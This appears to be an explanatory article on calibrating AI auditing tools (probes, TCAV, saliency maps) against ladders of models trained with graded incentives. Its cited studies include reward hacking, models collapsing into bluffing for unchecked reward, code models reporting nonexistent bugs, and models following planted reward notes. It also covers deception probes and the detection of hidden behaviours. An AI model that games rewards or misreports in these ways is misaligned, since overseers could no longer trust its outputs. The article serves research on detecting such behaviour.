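# Graded training incentives as a calibration test for auditing tools

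## What the test is and what it can show

An auditing tool is any method that inspects a language model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activations (the numbers passed between a network's layers while it runs) to find what the model learned or intends. A *probe*, for example, is a small classifier that reads a property such as dishonesty from the activations. Most of these tools return a number, but it is hard to know what that number measures because nobody has an independent record of what an ordinary model learned. Graded training incentives provide such a record. Researchers train a series of models, varying how strongly training favours some shortcut or misbehaviour, then check whether the tool's number rises with the strength of that incentive.

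Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built series of this kind for *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers intended. They trained six copies of a model on data with 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent cheating examples. A probe fitted only to the 0 and 100 per cent copies should then rank all six. It roughly did so for Falcon and Llama models, but for Qwen the scores levelled off at the higher percentages. The scores alone don't show whether the probe had reached the top of its range or the Qwen copies had stopped getting worse.

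The six copies take few resources to make because they share one base model and differ only in a small add-on. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. With a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only the add-on, which is the product of two thin matrices. *Reinforcement learning* does not require example answers. The model produces its own, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

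Researchers can use either method to deliberately give a model a known behaviour so that they can test tools on it. Such a model is called a *model organism*. The post *Three types of model organism* separates organisms that serve as worst cases for a safety technique, organisms that show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and organisms whose makers build in the feared property directly. A *ladder* is a set of models trained alike except for the strength of one incentive. It can use any of these approaches, provided researchers can adjust the incentive's strength.

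### Dose, reliance and reading

Three quantities describe each model on a ladder. The *assigned dose*, $d$, is the strength of the incentive or correlation that the experimenter put into training, such as the share of cheating examples. *Realised reliance*, $u$, is how strongly the trained model actually uses the cue or shows the behaviour, and researchers measure it by intervening: they change the cue and see whether the answer changes. The *reading*, $y$, is the number the auditing tool returns for that model. Leaving noise aside, the chain is

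$$d \;\longrightarrow\; u = f(d) \;\longrightarrow\; y = g(u).$$

If neither $f$ nor $g$ ever decreases, $g(f(d))$ never decreases either. This gives a *monotone response*, in which the reading never falls as the dose rises, beyond what noise explains. When the readings come out of order, $f$ or $g$ must decrease somewhere, but we can't tell which from the readings. Training may have failed to produce the graded behaviour, in which case even a perfectly good tool's readings won't follow the assigned dose.

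This matters in practice because $f$ can be very uneven. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a note such as "Reward: 5" appeared beside one option. Every target answer was correct. The dose was the probability $p$ that the note marked the correct option during training. To measure reliance, they moved the note to a wrong option and counted how often the model picked it. On mathematics questions, the fitted curves reached their midpoints only at $p$ of about 0.86 to 0.94, and went from 10 to 90 per cent of their rise over an interval of $p$ just 0.14 to 0.27 wide. By those fits, three models trained at doses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would hardly differ in reliance, so a tool that gave them all the same reading would be correct. The curve also depends on the model. At $p = 0.95$, Gemma followed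 the misplaced note less often than Qwen3 and Llama did.

The intervention is essential for detecting reliance on the note, because ordinary accuracy gives almost no sign of it. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained with a perfectly reliable note still averaged 72 to 78 per cent accuracy without it, but when the note was placed on a wrong option, they picked that option 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

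Under reinforcement learning, dose can predict reliance even less well. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded models with $r$ for an honest verdict with a certificate that a checker accepted, and with $b$ for a convenient verdict, which was not checked. Let $p$ now stand for the model's initial rate of valid certificates. Honesty should survive when $pr/b$ exceeds 1, because an honest attempt then earns more reward on average than a bluff. On one set of logic problems, every run at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed into bluffing, and all four runs at 0.95 ended mostly honest. At 0.93, honesty survived in one of two runs. Those two runs had the same dose and differed only in their random seed, so a tool that measures honesty correctly must give them different values.

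More incentive can also do harm. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the ratio to 3 on a bug-finding task, two code models learned to report bugs that weren't there. Over the course of training, the share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80 to 45 per cent for one model and from 74 to 52 per cent for the other. A tool that measured overall truthfulness should detect that decline, even though the assigned reward for honest bug reports had gone up.

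### Two senses of calibration

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines calibration as a two-step procedure. The first step establishes how an instrument's indications relate to reference values, including the uncertainty of both. The second uses that relation to convert a later indication into a measurement result. A ladder of graded training incentives supplies the reference values for an auditing tool. The reference value is the reliance that training actually produces, not the dose of incentive, so it has to be measured, just as a laboratory has to weigh a one-kilogram weight after casting it.

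People who build classifiers usually use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how well a tool's probabilities match actual frequencies. If a detector gives many answers a score of 0.8, about 80 per cent of them should be positive cases. This is more clearly called *probability calibration*, and a tool can do badly on it while still ranking cases fairly well. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false statements by language models, one detector was second best of six at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.638 (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing). But where its scores lay between 0.05 and 0.20, the actual rate of false statements was 0.39 to 0.69. The detector with the most accurate probabilities came fourth in ranking.

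Probability calibration is harder in an audit because the auditor has no labelled examples from the model under suspicion. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) addresses this problem for a score $\Lambda$ that adds up the evidence for one hypothesis about a model over another. If $\Lambda$ were a true log-likelihood ratio and the prior odds were even, the favoured hypothesis would have probability $1/(1+e^{-\Lambda})$. In practice, $\Lambda$ had a sizeable offset in several comparisons. A correction fitted on the audited model's answers to half of the questions worked on the other half, though it left the sums slightly underconfident. A ladder of graded incentives would not have supplied that correction by itself. It can show that a model scoring 0.6 cheats more than one scoring 0.4, but it doesn't make either score a probability.

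A single probe can also keep ranking cases well after its cutoff has stopped classifying them correctly. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to tell true from false cases before reinforcement learning, then held it fixed. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its original cutoff misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of the cases at stake. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which measure to use. If the question is whether the model still represents the truth, the ranking should stay accurate as honesty collapses, as it did here. The average score on those cases did shift with the bluffing.

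### What the intermediate models add

Researchers have mostly tested auditing tools on extremes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) compared "normal" models, whose measured reliance on a planted signal was below 0.1, with "spurious" models, where it was above 0.85, and included none in between. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated investigator could uncover hidden behaviours in 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 such behaviours. Both designs can expose a useless tool, but they don't vary the strength of a single incentive, so they can't show how weak a behaviour can become before the tool misses it.

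A tool can also easily pass a comparison of one planted model with one clean model by luck. A tool that returns random numbers has a 1 in 2 chance of ordering two models correctly, but only a 1 in 720 chance with six. A probe fitted to the two ends of the ladder has better odds than that, because only the models in between still test it. Any two points also lie on a monotone curve, so an experimenter who samples only the ends can miss a reading that climbs and then drops back.

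The intermediate models also make it possible to measure the slope of the tool's response. IUPAC's *sensitivity of a measuring system* defines sensitivity as the change in an instrument's indication divided by the change in the quantity measured, which is the slope of the calibration curve. The slope may differ from one part of the scale to another. In medical testing, sensitivity has a different meaning, the share of true cases that a test catches. If the slope drops to zero at the upper end, the tool has *saturated*, which means it can still tell a heavily trained model from a clean one but can no longer tell 50 per cent from 90. The levelling-off in the Qwen series could be saturation. It could equally be $f$ flattening, with the behaviour itself at its ceiling, and only a measurement of reliance can separate the two.

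The important quantity at the lower end is the *detection limit*, the lowest dose whose readings an auditor can tell apart, at stated error rates, from those of a *blank*, a model trained in the same way but with no incentive for the behaviour. For chemical analysis, JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.18 detection limit* ties the limit to the chance of claiming a substance that is absent and the chance of missing one that is present. The recommended default for each is 0.05. Estimating the first rate takes more than one blank, because readings vary between blanks. Jia and Wu's controls, which never saw a note in training, picked the misleadingly marked option on 12 to 16 per cent of items in the main comparison, but on 8.7 to 32 per cent in other runs. A planted model that picked it on 25 per cent of items would be above the first range but within the second.

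The same readings show whether the response climbs gradually or jumps. A jump in a plot against dose may come from training, as it did with the reward notes, but a jump in a plot against reliance comes from the tool. The tool is then better at detecting that reliance has passed some level than at measuring how much there is, which may be enough for deciding which models need a closer look.

### Steering sweeps answer another question

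Interpretability researchers already draw dose-response curves, but usually from *steering sweeps*, in which they add a chosen direction to one trained model's activations at increasing strength and record how its behaviour changes. *Criterion E2 — Graded Response*, part of a checklist for claims about mechanisms inside networks, requires at least seven strengths, an effect that grows with them, and a visible threshold and plateau. The plateau is meant to rule out general damage, because an intervention that only disrupted the network would keep making everything worse as its strength increased.

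Many sweeps fail to produce that curve. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait rose at small strengths, peaked and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. This is evidence against using the direction for control at high strength. It is little evidence against using it as a detector, because the sweep pushes one model into states that training may never produce, whereas a ladder changes the model's training and doesn't edit its activations directly.

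The clearest evidence that a probe can detect a trait well but steer it poorly comes from Yap (2026), *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Two probes predicted the model's tendencies to take risks and to use tools with almost equal accuracy on contrasting prompts ($R^2$ of 0.795 and 0.792, respectively). Steering along the tool-use direction changed what the model did, but steering along the risk direction only suppressed activity. The risk probe therefore fails a steering sweep, though it might still correctly rank a series of increasingly reckless models. A steering sweep can't show whether a probe ranks separately trained models correctly, even when its direction steers well.

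*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses a technique that falls between the two designs. It blends a model organism's weights with those of its base model, $W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$. For a low-rank adapter, this means scaling the adapter by $q$. Varying $q$ produces a graded series of models from a single training run. However, these models differ only in how much of one learned change they contain, and training with a weaker incentive might have taught the model something else.

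### What a rising reading leaves open

Even if the readings and reliance both rise with the dose, the tool may be measuring something else. Training on more of anything changes a model in several ways at once, so a more accurate description of the reading is $y = g(u, s)$, where $u$ is reliance and $s$ is every other property that changes from one dose to the next. If $y$ depends only on $s$, and $s$ rises with the dose, the readings will be perfectly monotone even though the tool can't detect the behaviour.

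In the cheating-data series, each increase in cheating examples replaced ordinary instruction data. A probe that detected the style or subject matter of the cheating dataset would therefore have produced the same order as a probe for reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues found that readings do depend on such side effects. They compared two organisms that showed the same planted quirk, about baking cakes, at the same rate of about 71 per cent. One could still hold a conversation, while the other had degenerated into repeating itself. The logit lens, a tool that converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions, turned up words related to the quirk more often in the intact model. Across 19 organisms, its success correlated at +0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. If stronger training incentives also reduced general competence, this tool's readings could fall while the planted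 behaviour grew stronger. A tool that detected the damage itself would give rising readings, and so pass the test without measuring the planted behaviour.

Adding more rungs or training runs would not remove this ambiguity, because $s$ would rise along with them. An experimenter has to vary $s$ while holding the incentive at zero. One way to do this is with a *sham ladder*, which grades something harmless to show how the tool responds when only the training data change.

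## A first worked example: captions in image classifiers

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a short ladder with a visible shortcut to test their tool, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote the name of the object at the bottom of each. With probability $p$, they replaced the correct word with a random one, such as "rabbit". A network trained on these pictures can classify them from the object, the caption, or a mixture of the two.

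Here $p$ measures noise, so a higher $p$ means a lower dose. At $p = 0$ the caption always matches the picture, and the incentive to use it is strongest. At $p = 1$ every caption is a random word that carries no information about the picture. The network trained at $p = 1$ is a good blank because its training pictures also had writing on them and lacked only the link between the writing and the class.

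Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and tested them on pictures without captions. A network that classifies from the object should stay accurate, while one that depends on the caption should get worse. Accuracy on these pictures therefore gives an approximate reference value for how much each network uses the object. It is a weaker guide to caption use, because a network that had learned both cues would also stay accurate, much as Jia and Wu's models did without their reward notes.

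### How TCAV turns a concept into a score

The user chooses a concept and collects pictures of it, along with some random pictures. The user then runs both sets through the trained network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The *concept activation vector* is the unit vector $v$ that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.

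The next step tests whether that direction matters to the network's answer. For a picture $x$ of a cab, let $a(x)$ be the activations at the chosen layer and $h$ the function that turns them into the network's raw output for "cab". The sensitivity

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the "cab" output rises as the activations move slightly towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of cab pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

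Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues refitted each vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed from 0.5, the expected score for a meaningless concept. For the caption experiment, they made one vector from each class's pictures and another from its captions, with all pixels outside the captions shuffled.

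Because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, it can saturate early. If all the cab pictures have a slightly positive sensitivity, the score is already 1 and can't rise if the network comes to depend more heavily on the concept. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for the size of the sensitivities.

### The scores and the saliency maps

For cabs, the image concept scored high at every noise level, and accuracy on caption-free pictures was high too. The network did not depend on the caption even when it was perfectly reliable. For cucumbers, the network sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the image. The image concept's score and caption-free accuracy both rose with the noise.

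The accuracy test shows that reliance changed little for the cab class. If Kim and colleagues had plotted the cab scores against $p$ alone, TCAV would have seemed to miss the change in incentive. The evidence for a graded response comes from the cucumber scores and is limited. Random scores would put four networks in the right order 1 time in 24, and with only one network at each noise level, we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

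They also tested *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel of a picture by its estimated importance to the network's answer. Fifty people recruited online looked at maps made by two methods from the networks at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two only 52 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

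This second test evaluated the maps and their readers together, so a failure could mean either that the maps lacked the information or that people couldn't extract it. Those problems call for different remedies. The comparison with TCAV was also uneven, because TCAV was given the caption as a named concept and returned a number for it.

### Comparing spurious with normal models

Later tests mostly dropped the intermediate levels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training data on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues then compared saliency maps with a reference mask that gave all the importance to the background. The saliency methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a scale of visual similarity where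 1 means identical.

The mask used to calculate these high scores was weighted by the saliency map of the same background without an animal, so the reference came partly from the tool under test. Against a plain mask of the background, two of the methods that had scored 0.89 and 0.98 fell to 0.063 and 0.075. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on this dataset could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so a correct map need not show only the background.

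Adebayo, Muelly and Kim returned to the question with Hal Abelson in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, this time measuring reliance directly. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. The *spurious score* is the probability that adding this signal to a picture the model had assigned to another class changes its prediction to the class that carried the signal in training. The cutoffs of 0.85 for spurious models and 0.1 for normal ones apply to this score, and a normal model had to score below 0.1 for every signal and class.

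They defined three measures of an explanation tool:

- *Known spurious signal detection* is the similarity between a spurious model's explanation of a picture containing the signal and a reference explanation that points only to the signal. Higher is better.
- *Cause for concern* compares the explanations that spurious and normal models give for ordinary pictures. High similarity is bad, because a person who had never seen the signal would notice nothing wrong.
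- *False alarm* compares the two models' explanations of pictures that do contain the signal. High similarity is bad here too, because the normal model would look guilty. A variant compares the normal model's explanation directly with the reference.

The first measure and the variant of the third use the same reference, so together they give readings for a planted model and a blank. The simplest method maps the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. On X-rays for estimating bone age, its maps scored 0.65 for matching the tag with the spurious model and 0.56 with the normal one. On dog breeds, the normal model scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the spurious model. Anyone who saw only the 0.71 would have concluded that the tool worked. Guided backpropagation, the method with the highest detection scores, also gave some of the strongest false alarms.

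None of the tools reliably revealed the problem when the user did not know what to look for, and the blurred background was hard to detect even when the user did. In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Among participants who were not warned about possible spurious signals, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

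Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed both the measures and the conclusion. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The other two measures also barely distinguished noise from ideal heatmaps. A similarity score can't be interpreted without a baseline. For the cause-for-concern measure, one useful baseline would be the similarity between two separately trained normal models.

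Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, fitted the classifier to explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on the rest. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, it identified the spurious networks from heatmaps with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, even when the pictures lacked the signal and came from classes that never had it. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. On a dataset of flat shapes, accuracy for the same kind of picture was only 59 to 69 per cent.

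So the information can be present even where a human reader misses it. However, the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the planted signal in question, knowledge that an auditor facing an unknown signal lacks. It could also use any difference between the two groups of networks, including side effects of the altered training data unrelated to reliance. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, 2023) also reached a more optimistic conclusion, finding that SHAP, discussed below, could reliably identify faulty behaviour.

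A model with a spurious score of 0.4, for example, belongs to neither group, but hospitals might often end up with such a model if only some of their X-rays carry a tag. Its heatmaps might show the tag faintly, or they might look normal because the tag appears only at higher scores. A classifier trained only on the two extremes would still have to put this model in one group or the other.

### Ladders with more levels

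Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already built a graded series of ten training sets. They pasted dogs into pictures of ten kinds of scene and trained networks to name the scene. In the first set, only the bamboo forests had dogs, so a dog identified the class. Each later set added dogs to one more class, until at $k = 1.0$ all ten had them and a dog carried no information about the class. To measure reliance on the dog, they compared accuracy on bamboo forests with and without it.

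| Share of classes with dogs, $k$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Drop (points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The drop stays between 14 and 21 points up to $k = 0.6$, then falls to nearly zero. Yang and Kim describe it as generally decreasing with $k$, but it looks more like a step, so ten evenly spaced values of $k$ produced roughly two levels of reliance.

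TCAV and a saliency method called Grad-CAM followed the drop closely and had the highest correlations with it, while the other methods' readings changed far less. But a tool can correlate well with these drops just by separating the first six networks from the last four. The result is therefore good evidence that TCAV and Grad-CAM can detect reliance on the dog, but weak evidence that they can measure how strong that reliance is. Been Kim co-wrote all three papers in which TCAV did best, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

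Zhou and colleagues wanted a firmer guarantee that a network used the planted cue. They collected photographs of similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred edge, to the pictures whose final label was positive. Without the artefact, a network's expected accuracy is at most $r$ (for $r$ of at least 0.5). A network with 95 per cent accuracy at $r = 0.5$ must therefore be using the artefact almost exclusively, and a correct map should assign nearly all the importance to it.

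None of the five saliency methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best. It is based on *Shapley values*, which divide credit among features by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. SHAP placed 69 per cent of the importance on artefact regions. These covered 40 per cent of the picture, so a random map would have placed 40 per cent there.

They then raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1.0 in six steps, training 120 networks across five artefacts and four pairs of species. The artefact stayed perfectly reliable while the competing cue, the bird itself, became more informative as $r$ rose. They calculated that, for a near-perfect network, the artefact's share of the credit should be at least $1.5 - r$, a bound that falls from 1 to 0.5 over the range. SHAP's reading fell clearly with $r$ for watermarks. The plain gradient method also followed the predicted range for watermarks,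 but only on pictures that had one. Neither method showed the trend for the other artefacts.

The reference value is much more reliable at $r = 0.5$ than at $r = 1.0$. At $r = 1.0$, a network could ignore the watermark and classify the bird, but the formula would still give the watermark half the credit because it depends on how well the watermark predicts the label. A tool that correctly reported no use of the watermark would then fall outside the expected range. Measuring each network's reliance by intervention would show whether the tool was right.

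Zhou and colleagues also ran something close to a sham ladder. They held $r$ at 0.5, so that accurate networks had to rely on the artefact, and varied how visible it was. For watermarks, they changed the font size from 7 to 15 pixels. Ideally the reading would stay flat, but SHAP's reading rose with visibility. SHAP on watermarks, the combination that responded most clearly to $r$, was therefore also sensitive to something other than reliance. An auditor who used it to compare two models with different watermarks could easily mistake a larger font for stronger dependence.

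Other researchers spaced their doses very differently. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks trained on 60,000 pictures, with a small pattern on 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100, 2,000 or 5,000 of them. Six of the nine levels use 20 pictures or fewer, so this spacing would suit a search for an auditing tool's detection limit, although the study examined what networks learn and did not calibrate such a tool.

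### Patches traced back to the training data

Most saliency methods examine only the picture being classified, so they can't point to a cue that isn't in it. For example, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to training pictures of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in a misclassified picture, which gave no hint that the missing square had caused the error.

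Their own tool looks for the cause in the training pictures. It first compares the direction in which a training picture would push the network's weights with the direction in which the test picture would push them. If $L$ is the network's loss (its error on a picture) and $\theta$ its weights, the score is

$$C = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big).$$

A training picture with a strongly negative $C$ is harmful, meaning that it would make the network worse on the test picture. The tool then calculates how $C$ changes with each pixel of the training picture to map the pixels responsible.

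In an appendix, Bacha and George tested this by training 17 small networks from scratch on pictures of dogs, ships and cars. They put a coloured patch on a different share of the dog pictures for each network, from 0 to 100 per cent. To measure how much each network relied on the patch, they added it to pictures of ships and checked whether the network still recognised them. To get the tool's reading, they took five patched ships per network, found the ten most harmful training pictures, and counted how many of the most important pixels lay inside the patch.

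As the share of training dogs with a patch rose, accuracy on patched ships fell and the tool's reading went up. Accuracy on dogs without the patch also fell, but only when nearly all the training dogs had one. Following a cue when it is present and needing it to answer correctly are therefore different kinds of reliance, and they can appear at different doses. An experimenter has to decide which of the two the tool should track.

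However, the reading may rise with the dose for a simpler reason. As the share of patched dogs grows, any dog picture the tool selects is more likely to contain a patch, and the tool can only highlight a patch that is there. The reading could therefore rise even if the tool were no better at finding what the network had learned. Scoring only patched training pictures at every dose above zero would remove this effect. Training more networks per dose would also help, because testing one network on five pictures can't show how much the reading varies between training runs.

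### From pictures to language models

Many of these methods are now mainly of historical interest, but TCAV is closely related to the probes that researchers use on language models. Both use a linear classifier to learn a direction in the activations from labelled examples. A probe usually measures how far a model's activations lie along that direction, whereas TCAV tests whether moving them along it would change the model's output. A probe can therefore give a high reading for information that the model represents but doesn't use. For example, a network might encode the word "cab" but classify the picture from the car.

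The problem with unknown signals also applies to deception probes. TCAV helped people only when they knew which concept to test, and a deception probe likewise depends on which examples of deception someone chose. A ladder built around the same kind of deception as those examples shows how well the probe measures that kind, but not whether it would respond to another.

In the picture experiments, a caption or a patch occupies known pixels, so researchers can check a single explanation against the cue's location. This check is harder to reproduce for deception, which has no such location in a model's answer, so experimenters have to rely much more on comparing whole models.

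## Choosing what to grade and on what scale

Anyone who builds a ladder of language models first has to decide what to vary. There are five main options.

| Lever | What varies from model to model | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a cue | How often the cue points to the right answer | Skill at the task without the cue |
| Share of bad examples | How much of the data shows the behaviour | Topic and style of the data, general competence |
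| Reward for the behaviour | How much, or how often, reinforcement learning pays for it | Task performance, differences between repeated runs |
| Training length | How many updates the model receives | Everything else that training changes |
| Adapter scaling | How much of one finished change is applied | Nothing is retrained, so the incentive is the same throughout |

The first and third levers can change which policy is best for the model. If a cue marks the right answer 60 per cent of the time, a model that always follows it gets 40 per cent of its training examples wrong. At 95 per cent, it gets only 5 per cent wrong. The share of examples that contain the cue works differently. Following a perfectly reliable cue is right every time it appears, whether it appears in 1 per cent of the examples or 10 per cent. Given enough training, models at the two shares should end up behaving much the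 same, so a difference between them mostly reflects how far each had got when training stopped. A scale based on share can still be useful, but changing the learning rate may change how strongly the model at each level follows the cue.

### How reliably a cue predicts the answer

Jia and Wu's reward notes are an example of the first lever. Each note marks the correct option with probability $p$ and a random wrong option otherwise. The questions, the correct target answers and the number of notes stay the same at every dose, so only the agreement between note and answer changes.

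Qwen3 was trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, at two doses with three random seeds each. The models followed a misplaced note on 5.3 per cent of questions at $p = 0.5$ and on 94.6 per cent at $p = 1$. Accuracy without a note fell only from 91.0 to 86.0 per cent. This is close to ideal for a ladder, because reliance on the note rises sharply while ability changes little.

The lever was much less clean on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that they turned into multiple-choice questions. Accuracy without the note fell from between 81 and 87 per cent at $p = 0.5$ to between 32 and 41 per cent at $p = 1$. A good part of that fall came just where reliance was rising:

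| Model | Onset of note-following (fitted $p$) | Accuracy without note at $p = 0.90$ | at $0.95$ | at $0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 68.9% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 66.8% | 62.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemma | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 80.8% | 71.2% | 60.8% |

A tool that detected only models getting worse at mathematics would give rising readings on this ladder. Jia and Wu don't offer a causal explanation for the decline in mathematics, since their training settings and prompt templates also differed between tasks.

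The onset depends on the model, and probably on the training method too. In single runs on a fourth model, Olmo-3, adapters of all eight sizes produced strong note-following at high reliability. The onset came later with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, so a threshold found with a small adapter may be wrong for a fully fine-tuned model.

Jia and Wu suggest that the rise may come so late because training favours the simpler rule once the note is reliable enough, but they didn't measure how simple each rule is. The models may instead start relying on the note once it is right more often than they are. They scored 81 to 87 per cent on their own at $p = 0.5$, and the onsets are slightly above that. This is a guess from three models on one task. Repeating the sweep with harder questions would test it, because the onset should then be lower.

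### A sweep with a meaningless point

Jia and Wu also varied $\beta$, a setting in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. A higher $\beta$ holds the model more strongly to its starting point, so training should change it less. The note was perfectly reliable throughout.

The trained models began with some reasoning, so the usual eight-token test cut them off before they answered. Jia and Wu instead compared the scores the models gave to the option letters and counted how often the wrongly marked letter scored highest. It did so on 80.9 per cent of questions at $\beta = 0.05$, 61.9 per cent at 0.1 and 17.3 per cent at 0.5.

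This looks like a good graded response, but the last point, at $\beta = 0.5$, is meaningless. Option A came top on all 300 questions there, whether or not there was a note. The misplaced note was on option A in 52 of them, or 17.3 per cent. The standard deviation over three seeds was exactly zero, which alone should make an experimenter suspicious.

The measurement was also partly stuck at $\beta = 0.1$, where option A ranked first on 221 to 229 questions when there was no note. But on the 248 questions where the misplaced note was on another option, the marked letter ranked first 52 to 58 per cent of the time, so the sweep has two usable points. Repeating the measurement without the note takes little extra work and can reveal this problem. At $\beta = 0.5$, the result is 17.3 per cent with or without the note.

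### Where the scale starts

With four options, the zero point is $p = 0.25$, because a note that is right a quarter of the time does no better than chance. A note with $p = 0.5$ is informative, since it is right twice as often as chance.

The amount of information can be worked out exactly. Suppose a question has $k$ options, each equally likely to be correct. Before seeing the note, a reader who knows nothing else has $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty about the answer. The note leaves two things uncertain. One is whether the note is right, which amounts to

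$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The other arises only when the note is wrong, with probability $1-p$. The correct answer is then one of the $k-1$ remaining options, and if errors are spread evenly over them, this adds $\log_2(k-1)$ bits. Subtracting what remains from the starting uncertainty gives the information in the note:

$$I(p) = \log_2 k - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2(k-1).$$

The slope of this curve is $\log_2\frac{p(k-1)}{1-p}$, which is zero at $p = 1/k$. The information is also zero there, because the note is then placed at random. Below $1/k$ it rises again, since the note starts to show which option to avoid. For four options:

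| $p$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information (bits) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 1.63 | 2 |

Equal steps in $p$ therefore don't add equal amounts of information. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.19 bits, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.63. Five doses separated by equal amounts of information would be at about 0.25, 0.65, 0.81, 0.93 and 1. With five options, as in Jia and Wu's common-sense training data, $p = 0.2$ carries no information and $p = 0.5$ carries 0.32 bits.

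The ARC results weakly suggest that $p = 0.5$ isn't a blank. One of those models got 10.4 per cent of questions wrong when the note was misplaced. The marked option was picked at random from the wrong ones, so if the model had ignored the note, it should have chosen that option in about a third of those errors, or 3.5 per cent of questions. Averaged over the three seeds, the models chose it on 5.3 per cent. The excess could come from a weak dependence on the note learned in training, or from a habit the model already had. Runs at $p = 0.25$ would help to distinguish between these explanations.

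Bits are a better scale than $p$ for describing the dose, but the response still isn't linear in bits. On four-option questions, onsets at $p = 0.88$ and $p = 0.94$ would correspond to 1.28 and 1.58 bits, still well past the middle of the scale. The formula also assumes a reader who can't read the question, so it overstates the note's value to a model that can already solve it.

We also can't use bits to compare different cues. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to rate picture quality from 1 to 5. They added a text cue to each prompt, and the cue matched the human rating, high or low, on about 90 per cent of the pictures. After training, switching the cue while keeping the picture the same moved the rating by 0.11 when the cue was an arbitrary letter (A or B), by 0.59 when it was the length of an irrelevant passage, and by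 about 1.4 when it described the source as good or bad or suggested a rating. The effects differed even though all four cues had about the same correlation with the human rating, so a ladder should use one cue throughout.

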